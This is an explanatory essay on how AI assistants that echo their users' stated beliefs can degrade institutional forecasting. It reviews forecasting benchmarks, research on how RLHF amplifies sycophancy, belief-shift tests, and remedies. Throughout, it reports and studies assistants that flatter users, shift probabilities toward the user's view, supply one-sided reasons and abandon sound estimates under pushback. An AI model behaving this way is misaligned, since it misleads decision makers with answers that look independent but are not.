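# AI Advisers That Echo Decision Makers' Beliefs and the Risk to Institutional Forecasting

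## Forecasting in institutions and the assistant that agrees

Governments and companies act on forecasts of wars, inflation and next year's sales. The people who write these forecasts increasingly consult AI assistants, programs that use a large language model (LLM) to answer requests in ordinary prose. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. But assistants also tend to lean toward what the user has already said, so an institution that consults one may become more confident in what it already believed.

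Suppose a rival state has moved troops to a disputed border, and a planning chief in a defence ministry thinks it will back down. She asks an assistant to "assess why" the rival will do so. The assistant can comply using only true statements, such as that the rival's currency is weak, its army is short of fuel, and it withdrew from a similar standoff ten years ago. She gets a page of reasons for one outcome but no estimate of its probability, because she did not ask for one and her wording revealed the answer she expected. She could have used a neutral prompt, which does not reveal the answer the user expects or prefers, such as "How probable is it that the rival withdraws its troops by 30 June, and what are the main considerations on each side?"

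Before typing anything, the chief had a prior of, say, 70%. A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before seeing new evidence. Her wording revealed part of it as a stated belief, which is any opinion or probability that a user reveals to the assistant, directly or through the phrasing of a request. An assistant can be right to give a stated belief some weight. The chief may have read diplomatic cables that the model has never seen, in which case her confidence is itself some evidence. Sycophancy is a shift toward the user's beliefs or wishes by more than the information in them justifies. Researchers measure it by asking the same question several times with different stated beliefs attached. An echo is an answer that returns the user's belief with little or no new information but looks like independent support.

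The problem can spread from the chief to the rest of the ministry. Suppose she mentions in her memo that an AI assessment also predicts a withdrawal, and a colleague who would have said 50% reads it and says 65%. The committee has lost an independent estimate, a forecast made without knowledge of the other forecasts it will be compared or combined with. People who study committees have long worried about groupthink, a group's tendency to protect agreement rather than examine alternatives. Experimental support for that theory is patchy, but an assistant that agrees with its user is at least a plausible new source of the same problem.

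### Forecasts that nobody scores

Institutions forecast much more than border crises. Intelligence analysts estimate what foreign governments will do. Finance ministries project growth and tax receipts, and health departments project demand for hospital beds. Companies forecast sales and the return on proposed factories.

A sales forecast can be checked against the real figure at the end of the quarter, but many other institutional forecasts are never scored. If an estimate says only that a rival "may well" back down, with no probability or date, no later event can contradict it. Decisions also change outcomes. If the ministry reinforces the border and the rival then leaves, nobody learns what the rival would have done otherwise. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the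 cold war disagreed about nearly everything. Tetlock began collecting predictions that events could confirm or refute, and the specialists turned out to be barely better than chance. His later work described a small group who were much better, the superforecasters, identified by their record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

Once a forecast has a probability and a deadline, scoring it is easy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

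Suppose the chief faces ten such standoffs over her career, says 70% each time, and the rival backs down in six of them. Each of the six adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to her total and each of the other four adds 0.7² = 0.49, so her mean score is (6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. Now suppose that each time she first reads a page of supporting reasons and goes up to 85%. The six then add 0.0225 each and the four add 0.7225 each, which raises her mean to 0.3025. She still expects the same outcome in every case, but her forecasts are now worse than saying 50% every time. A colleague who said 60% throughout would have scored 0.24. That colleague is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

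### How accurately AI forecasts

The most-cited comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from time series such as share prices. The other half are "market questions" from platforms where people bet on events or submit probabilities. The headline index adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and rescales them so that a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford put the typical superforecaster at 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems at 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

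The gap between models and superforecasters closed quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than every model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

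Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether the system's accuracy differed detectably from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 41% of the time by chance. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and the institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, a first for any model. The institute gave that some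 weight because market questions more often call for judgment about one-off events.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on the news. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. By 20 August a bot was leading it and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory in the seasonal cup. With about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition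 matches.

Metaculus runs a more careful comparison in its FutureEval series. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the organisers hide the Pros' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. They pool each side's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and score the two teams against each other. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by 20.03 points per question. In spring 2026, they lost by 1.25 points over 99 questions, a margin that Metaculus could not distinguish from zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, puts the Pros ahead by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. The Pros did better in the individual ranking, where four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots come this close to the Pros, as a team that pooled all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points.

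A planning chief is more likely to have a general AI assistant than a specialised forecasting system. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the matter, disputes the ForecastBench finding. Several of its points are sound. *Not So Fast*, published a week after the parity announcement, notes that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally argue in teams and revise as news arrives. AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing their scores with the human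 ones requires a statistical adjustment. The institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported another concern from superforecasters, that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

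FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its human forecasters are current, work on the same questions as the bots and count as a team. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that Pros led "by a large margin", but the two seasons of results since then no longer support that claim. It now looks well established that the best bots do about as well as very good humans on short-range questions with clear answers.

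Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to dismiss. Its example of a market question that supposedly requires judgment is whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can largely answer. Decision makers ask about geopolitical problems with little data behind them, and they tend to ask conditional questions, such as whether the rival would back down if the ministry sent reinforcements. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

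AI forecasters can also copy the market. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market and wrote in its rationale that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut 100% while the market stood in the low 90s. They were right, but their advantage was small, because a 92% forecast that comes true scores 0.0064 on the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect.

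In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged on market questions would score 70.93 on the index. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the few lucky winners expected in 527 tests. Without the correction, two entries stand out, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, the same two that other people had already singled out for comparison.

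The criticism barely changes the finding of parity on market questions, since the humans saw the price too and some of them cited it in their reasoning. But it does make that parity less informative for a ministry, because the market score mostly measures how well a forecaster improves on a price that a crowd has already produced, and a border standoff may have no such price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Those models had no access to news, so 51.5 understates what a current system with a search tool can do, and the Pros' narrow win in FutureEval is probably the better guide.

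### From neutral questions to conversations

In all of these tests, the question comes from someone who takes no side, and that matters more here than the exact ranking. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots contains the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. The bot has to describe one scenario that ends in No and another that ends in Yes before it gives a probability. Nothing in the template indicates what anyone hopes or believes.

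ForecastBench does include one outside opinion in the prompt, the market price, and its baseline models gained about 16 points from having it. It makes sense for a model to rely on the market price, which carries a lot of information. The chief's 70% would also appear in the prompt, as a figure or a hint, but it may carry very little. We can't tell from the leaderboards whether a model gives each the weight it deserves.

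The chief will also want more than a number. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of limited use to decision makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. AI can answer such follow-up questions at a price more people can afford. One specialised forecast took five minutes and cost Astral Codex Ten $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Follow-up questions also reveal what the person asking already believes. The same article remarks, about political opinions, that an assistant at its worst will infer a user's views from earlier chats and repeat them as its own. Unlike a political opinion, a forecast about a rival's intentions will eventually be proved right or wrong by events, but the chief has to act before then. Does a model that forecasts well when asked neutrally remain accurate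 in a conversation with someone who has already taken a side?

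## How a user's stated belief changes an assistant's answer

Most assistants move partway toward a belief the user states, even when the user gives no reason for it. How far they move varies a lot. In a comparison from August 2026, one leading model hardly moved when users discussed a claim with it, while another moved more than a quarter as far as the user did. Every model moved further when the user gave it a task. The planning chief's request to "assess why" the rival will back down was a task of this kind.

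### How training on ratings rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to give answers that people like, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers to predict which ones raters would choose. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it departs from the original model.

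That last step can turn raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user into a strong tendency for the assistant to agree. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time. In the standard formula, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so the agreeing answer scores ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(β × 0.5), where β stands for how hard the developer optimises. If the original model agreed half the time and β is 4, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 7.4, and the trained assistant agrees 88% of the time.

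Those numbers are illustrative, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the same mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and looked for it in real reward models. For each of a set of questions in which the user holds a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then had a model write several drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. So training on ratings pushes toward the truth on most questions, but away from it on a large minority. The theory also predicts that the effect vanishes when the original model almost never produces the alternative answer, but few forecasting questions meet that condition.

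In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected and found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because a supportive answer feels better to read or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They have not tested this conjecture.

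The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that the update had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable. OpenAI said that training had put too much weight on short-term signals of what users preferred. That explanation fits the theory, though one incident can't confirm it.

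Ratings are probably not the only reason models echo users' beliefs. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the least compliant model chose it 46.6% of the time. Two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, were plain text predictors never trained on ratings. Such a model may simply repeat a letter it has just seen, without any tendency to please users, but this would mislead the chief just as badly.

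### Which kinds of agreement damage a forecast

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, some of which matter more to a forecaster than others. In the most direct one, the assistant adopts the user's answer from the start, so a user who expects a withdrawal gets a higher probability of one than a user who doesn't. The forecast is then wrong by however much the assistant shifted its estimate without good reason.

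An assistant can also give a sound estimate and abandon it when the user objects. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this in GPT-5.4 and six open models. They first asked each question 50 or 100 times to see whether the model always gave the same answer. Then they suggested a new, wrong option and let the model switch. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when its earlier answers had all been the same and 29.9% of the time when they had varied. On economics questions, the averages for all seven models were 10.1% and 37.6%.

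Some of that difference is reasonable, since a less certain adviser should be easier to persuade. It is still a problem for forecasting. Nobody knows yet whether the rival will withdraw, so a model's answer is likely to be uncertain, and an impatient reply from the chief may be enough to change it.

Selective argument is harder to detect, because a page of true reasons like the chief's contains no number to check. It misleads her if she takes the reasons as a fair sample of the evidence.

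Flattery does the least direct harm, because an assistant can praise the chief's analysis and still give her an accurate probability. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., Science, 2026), one of the best-known recent papers on sycophancy, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. But the users were asking for interpersonal advice, such as whether they had behaved well in a quarrel. This limits what forecasters can learn from the paper, since a model that endorses users' behavior too readily may or may not shift its estimate of how likely a troop withdrawal is.

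### The belief-shift test

A belief-shift test measures how much an assistant's answer changes when the user's stated belief changes. Suppose a user asks whether the rival will withdraw its troops by 30 June and says she puts the chance at 20%. The assistant answers 33%. In a fresh conversation with otherwise identical wording, she says 80%, and the assistant answers 57%. Raising her stated belief by 60 points raised the answer by 24 points, so the slope is 24/60 = 0.4. The slope is 0 if the stated belief has no effect and 1 if the answer moves point for point with it.

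A user could easily miss the effect, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose the same assistant, given a neutral prompt, puts the chance that the rival will go at 45%. The chief says 70%. With a slope of 0.4 around a midpoint of 50%, the assistant tells her 53%. Her stated belief has changed its forecast from "probably stay" to "probably go", but she may take the answer for mild disagreement because 53% is well below her own figure.

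Answers vary from one run to the next, so a test needs many questions and repeated runs. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) bases its test on 349 claims about subjects such as nutrition, history and politics. Two AI models generated roughly 32 requests for each claim, written as if by believers, sceptics and neutral users. The same models then judged how probable the user seemed to think the claim was and how probable the assistant's answer made it sound. This method detects answers that lean toward the user without stating a number, including some selective argument that a test of stated probabilities would miss.

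The score is the slope between the two judgments, multiplied by 100. Botas and colleagues measure both judgments in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which going from 95% to 99% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 55%. On that scale, the illustrative assistant scores about 36 instead of 40.

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher when users assigned a task, such as drafting a memo that took the claim for granted, than in conversation. In conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 ranged from +1 to +28, with Grok 4.6 at +14. Claude Fable 5 rose from +1 in conversation to +19 on tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from +7 to +18, Gemini 3.7 Flash from +16 to +65, and GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, from +28 to +70.

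Users often want an assistant to go along with a premise, as when someone preparing one side of a school debate needs arguments for that side. Botas and colleagues therefore counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user or to others, as when a doctor asks for a report that justifies discharging a patient by saying the symptoms are harmless. An assistant can do such a task and still correct the premise. When asked for a health sign containing an inflated figure, Claude Fable 5 wrote it with a corrected figure, whereas Grok 4.6 repeated the inflated one.

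The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Scoring with only one of the two judges, rather than only the other, raised the task scores by 6 to 34 points, depending on the model, but barely changed the models' order. The test used single messages in English, so it doesn't measure what happens when a user keeps insisting. Conlon and Schwardmann have compared even more models, 54 in all.

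### When the user's belief is evidence

A slope above zero can be justified. Suppose the chief's long record shows that she leaned toward predicting a withdrawal twice as often when rivals went on to withdraw as when they stayed. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it is twice as probable if the rival will withdraw as if it will stay. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so the assistant's initial 45%, or odds of 45 to 55, becomes 90 to 55, or 62%. An assistant that moves to 62% on hearing her opinion has reasoned correctly, but if it moves to 75%, the extra 13 points are sycophancy. If her record is no better than chance, the ratio is 1, her opinion is uninformative, and the assistant should stay at 45%.

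The assistant and the people testing it seldom have the chief's record. Botas and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing claims on which an ordinary user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and by discarding requests that contained new evidence. That works for public facts about nutrition but not for a chief who reads diplomatic cables, because the chief may know things the model doesn't.

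Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead compared the effect of the user's belief with that of somebody else's. They asked six models for probabilities on three kinds of question: how an unfinished conversation, such as a negotiation, would end; whether an action was moral; and whether a given culture would accept it. Each question came in three versions. One stated no belief, one said that a person with a randomly chosen first name believed the outcome would occur, and one said that the user believed it. The table converts the average shifts into probabilities for a question that the model would answer with 50% if no belief were stated.

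| Model | A third party believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o mini's answers moved ten points toward a belief when the user stated it and eight points when it was attributed to a stranger (middle column), so only two points of the shift were specific to the user. The smallest Llama model's answers moved 26 points for the user's belief and did not move for the stranger's. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in all six models.

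The stranger is an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, mentioning only one person's opinion may itself hint at what the user thinks. The belief of someone with a common first name also seems like a poor reason for a model to move eight points. BASIL therefore measures only how much more a model defers to the user than to a stranger, and a model could do well on that measure while still being far too easy to sway.

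None of these studies scored a model's probabilities against real events after a user had taken a side. BASIL's conversation task comes closest because its conversations have known endings, but Atwell and colleagues measured how far the probabilities moved and how consistent they were, not whether the user's belief made them less accurate. To measure how much the chief's opinion reduces accuracy, researchers would have to run a belief-shift test on resolved forecasting questions and compare the Brier scores for each stated belief.

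### Whether rank increases deference

If a stated belief can be evidence, an expert's belief should usually count for more. Studies disagree on whether assistants give it more weight. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, for example as a professor of computer science. The claimed level changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. Grammatical person did matter, as "I believe" changed the models' answers more than "they believe" did.

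Guo and colleagues found the opposite in larger and newer models, which yielded more to users who seemed to be experts, whether the models' answers to a question had been unanimous or had varied.

Beliefs attributed to experts other than the user clearly affect a model's answers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models questions from the US medical licensing exam along with a hint that named a wrong answer. When the hint was attributed to a "Board-Certified Physician", accuracy fell from a baseline of roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise reports that the stated source of a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) can influence a model more than the information in the belief.

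Some of this deference is reasonable rather than sycophantic. A model that gets 60% of licensing questions right should give weight to a physician's opinion, and it cannot detect that the experimenters made every hint wrong. But rank is a much worse guide in forecasting than in medicine. The eminent analysts whose predictions Tetlock collected were barely better than chance, so the likelihood ratio of their opinions was close to 1. An assistant that has learned to defer to physicians may defer in the same way to a head of planning whose forecasting record doesn't justify it. Because Guo and colleagues tested the more capable models, it is safer for the chief to assume that her job title increases her opinion's influence on the assistant's answer.

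### Training the tendency out

Since training on ratings can reward agreement, one remedy is to change the reward. In their paper on RLHF, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. They have not yet tested this minimal penalty, although they cite earlier experiments in which a cruder one worked. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and nobody yet knows whether a belief about an open forecasting question is false. A developer could presumably train on old questions whose answers are known and hope that the effect carries over to open ones.

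Atwell and colleagues tried remedies that don't require knowing the right answer to every question. They asked each model for its initial probability of an outcome, and for how likely some new evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these they used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's final probability should have been, and counted any difference from its actual final probability as error. Stating the user's belief didn't always increase this error. When a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, the user's belief often moved it closer to the correct figure, though the model was responding to the user rather than weighing the evidence better.

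They first tried calibration, adjusting the initial probabilities to match how often the outcomes occurred and then scaling the final probabilities to fit. This made the models more consistent with Bayes' rule but barely changed their response to the user's belief. GPT-4o mini's total shift was 0.398 in log-odds before calibration and 0.402 after. This is expected because the method multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the user has stated a belief, which leaves the gap between the two answers in log-odds unchanged. A model can therefore be well calibrated on neutral questions and still be sycophantic.

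Atwell and colleagues got larger effects from two retraining methods, which they tried only on the smallest Llama model. BayesSFT trains a model on its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO trains it to favour the more consistent of two candidate answers. The model's total shift toward the user fell from 1.161 to 0.776 with BayesSFT and to 0.696 with BayesDPO. When they asked each question five times, BayesDPO again reduced the shift, from 0.505 to 0.344, but BayesSFT increased it to 0.774. BayesSFT also closed the gap between the user's effect and a stranger's, largely by making the model follow strangers, whose effect rose from about zero to 0.657. It is too early to expect either method to work on a large commercial assistant.

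A simpler option is to instruct the model to judge independently. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Chinese models with more than 12,000 yes-or-no questions. A wrong belief from the user reduced the share of correct answers by up to 5.2 percentage points. Adding the instruction raised Qwen's share by as much as 7.2 points but didn't help DeepSeek or Doubao, and it sometimes turned correct answers into "uncertain". The equivalent in forecasting would be an assistant that stops echoing the chief but moves its estimates toward 50% regardless of the evidence.

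*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) gives a reason to expect such side effects. It argues that models follow users for much the same reason that they follow any new information in a prompt. The researchers gave four frontier models questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also moved toward the user's claim about as far when told that only a private grader would see their reply, which counts against the idea that they were seeking the user's approval.

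If the same process makes a model defer to users and to reliable sources, suppressing sycophancy may also make the model stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the source's suggestions were correct. Opus 5 may just have been surer of its answers. But within each model, instructions against deferring to the user reduced the influence of both the user and reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated, which a difference in confidence between the models doesn't explain.

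Shapira and colleagues then found 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models and set them to zero. The models deferred less to users and kept nearly all their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts and reference works. The change had no consistent effect on flattery, so a developer that fixes one kind of sycophancy can't assume it has fixed the others.

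These results come from current methods and don't rule out training that separates the two responses. But they do mean that a low slope on a belief-shift test is not enough to recommend an assistant. The test should also include a version in which the chief supplies real evidence, such as a cable reporting that the rival's fuel convoys have turned back, because an assistant that ignores her hunch is not useful to her if it also ignores the cable.

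## Why uninformative agreement raises confidence

An assistant's agreement can mislead a reader even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. To use the rule, she has to estimate how likely the assistant would have been to agree if her belief were false. If she assumes it would have disagreed, but it would have agreed either way, her confidence will rise when it shouldn't.

### Three supporting arguments

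Suppose a forecaster on the planning chief's staff puts the chance of a withdrawal at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks an AI assistant why the rival will back down and gets the same three reasons the chief got, about the rival's currency, fuel and history. He thinks he is twice as likely to see each reason when the rival will withdraw as when it will stay, so he gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. His odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%.

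But he asked for reasons to expect a withdrawal, and an assistant that complies with such requests would have found three whatever the rival was planning. He has learned only that the assistant produced three reasons. If it was equally likely to do so whether or not the rival planned to withdraw, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his forecast should stay at 60%.

If 60% is the right probability, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 92% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.92² ≈ 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%. The extra penalty is the square of the difference between his forecast and the right probability.

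Most assistants are not this uninformative. Real advice can contain enough information to outweigh the sycophancy, as it did in one large experiment. Suppose the assistant offers a supporting argument 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Each argument has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and three of them justify raising confidence from 60% to 68%. Even that increase assumes the assistant weighs the evidence afresh for each argument. If it picks a side once and writes all three to match, they count as one argument and justify only 63%.

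The same assistant objects 10% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. A single objection should lower the forecaster's confidence from 60% to 43%, and he would need about six supporting arguments to return to 60%. The assistant's objections are more informative than its agreement because it usually agrees whether or not the claim is true. But they are informative only if they depend on the evidence. If the assistant were instructed to object to everything, its objections would be as uninformative as its praise.

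### True facts from a selective source

The weight of a true statement depends on how the speaker chose it, so it is not enough for the forecaster to check that all three facts are true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both kinds equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the forecaster gave each argument.

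If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the listener should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. If the speaker names three heads whenever the ten flips contain at least three, the listener should be only 59% confident, because even a coin that favours tails will usually produce at least three heads in ten flips. If the speaker has listed every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the listener should be only 6% confident.

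An assistant that looks for reasons to expect a withdrawal is most like the speaker who names three heads whenever the flips include at least three. It also has far more evidence to choose from than ten flips. With a hundred flips, almost any coin would produce at least three heads, so the ratio would be very close to 1.

Selected facts still count as evidence, and the essay warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Selection matters because it hides facts on the other side, so it matters much less to a reader who already knows those facts. If the forecaster has studied the case for the rival staying put and did not know about the fuel shortage, he should give the shortage nearly full weight.

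The quality of the assistant's reasons can also be informative, even when the fact that it found some is not. Many false claims have no good arguments for them, so if the assistant looks for reasons to expect a withdrawal and returns only weak ones, the forecaster should probably lower his estimate. Unfortunately, a language model can make weak reasons sound persuasive.

### When the data come from the user's own hypothesis

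*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a general model of this problem. A user has seen initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs, so a hypothesis she considers 60% likely has a 60% chance of being the one she mentions.

An impartial chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis, h*, and returns an example drawn from the real world. As examples accumulate, her beliefs settle on whichever hypothesis she is considering that best fits the world, which is the truth if it is among them. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h*), the distribution of data she would expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates as if the examples had come from the real world.

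Batista and Griffiths prove that the exchange leaves beliefs unchanged on average, across the hypotheses users might mention and the examples they might receive. For example, 90 forecasters might all start out 60% confident that the rival will withdraw, so 54 tell their assistants that it will withdraw and 36 say it will stay. Each assistant returns one piece of evidence, which supports the stated view two times in three. As a result, 36 of the first group and 12 of the second receive evidence for withdrawal. Those 48 people double their odds and rise to 75%, while the other 42 halve theirs and fall to 43%. The group's average is still 60%.

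Individual forecasts do worse than their average. A forecaster who keeps receiving examples drawn from her own hypothesis grows steadily more certain of it. Eventually about 54 of the forecasters will be nearly sure of a withdrawal and 36 nearly sure of the opposite, whatever the rival is planning. If 60% was the right probability, each forecaster's expected Brier score doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. The average of all 90 forecasts would still score 0.24, which matters for pooling. This can happen simply because the forecasters are wrong about where their evidence came from, even if none of them is biased toward evidence that agrees with them.

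The result that averages don't move assumes that people mention hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, which seems unrealistic for a ministry. A forecaster at 60% would more naturally mention the outcome he thinks more likely. If all 90 say "withdraw", 60 of them rise to 75%, 30 fall to 43%, and the average rises from 60% to 64%. A group that shares a leaning can therefore drift further that way with no new information about the world.

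### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a variant of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, an assistant running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

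People usually begin with a guess that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the assistant shows 8-10-12, the sequence fits that guess, but it also fits many others. The experiment varied how the assistant chose its sequences.

| Sequences the assistant showed | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
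| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant's users were the least likely to find the rule, yet they became more confident. Participants shown random sequences found it five times as often. In a fifth group, the assistant praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. That rate was no lower than the default assistant's, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than a flattering tone.

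The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming sequences was not statistically significant. One reason may be that a participant whose guess is contradicted can move on to another rule that is too narrow. For example, 2-8-14, one of Batista and Griffiths's contradicting sequences, refutes "goes up by two" but still rises in equal steps. Random sequences ruled out several wrong guesses at once because they didn't depend on any guess. However, among participants who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with contradicting sequences and rose by 10.5 with confirming ones.

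Batista and Griffiths also report that the default assistant was statistically equivalent to the deliberately confirming one, but for discovery they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is twice the default group's discovery rate, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. The evidence that the default assistant differed from random sequences is much stronger.

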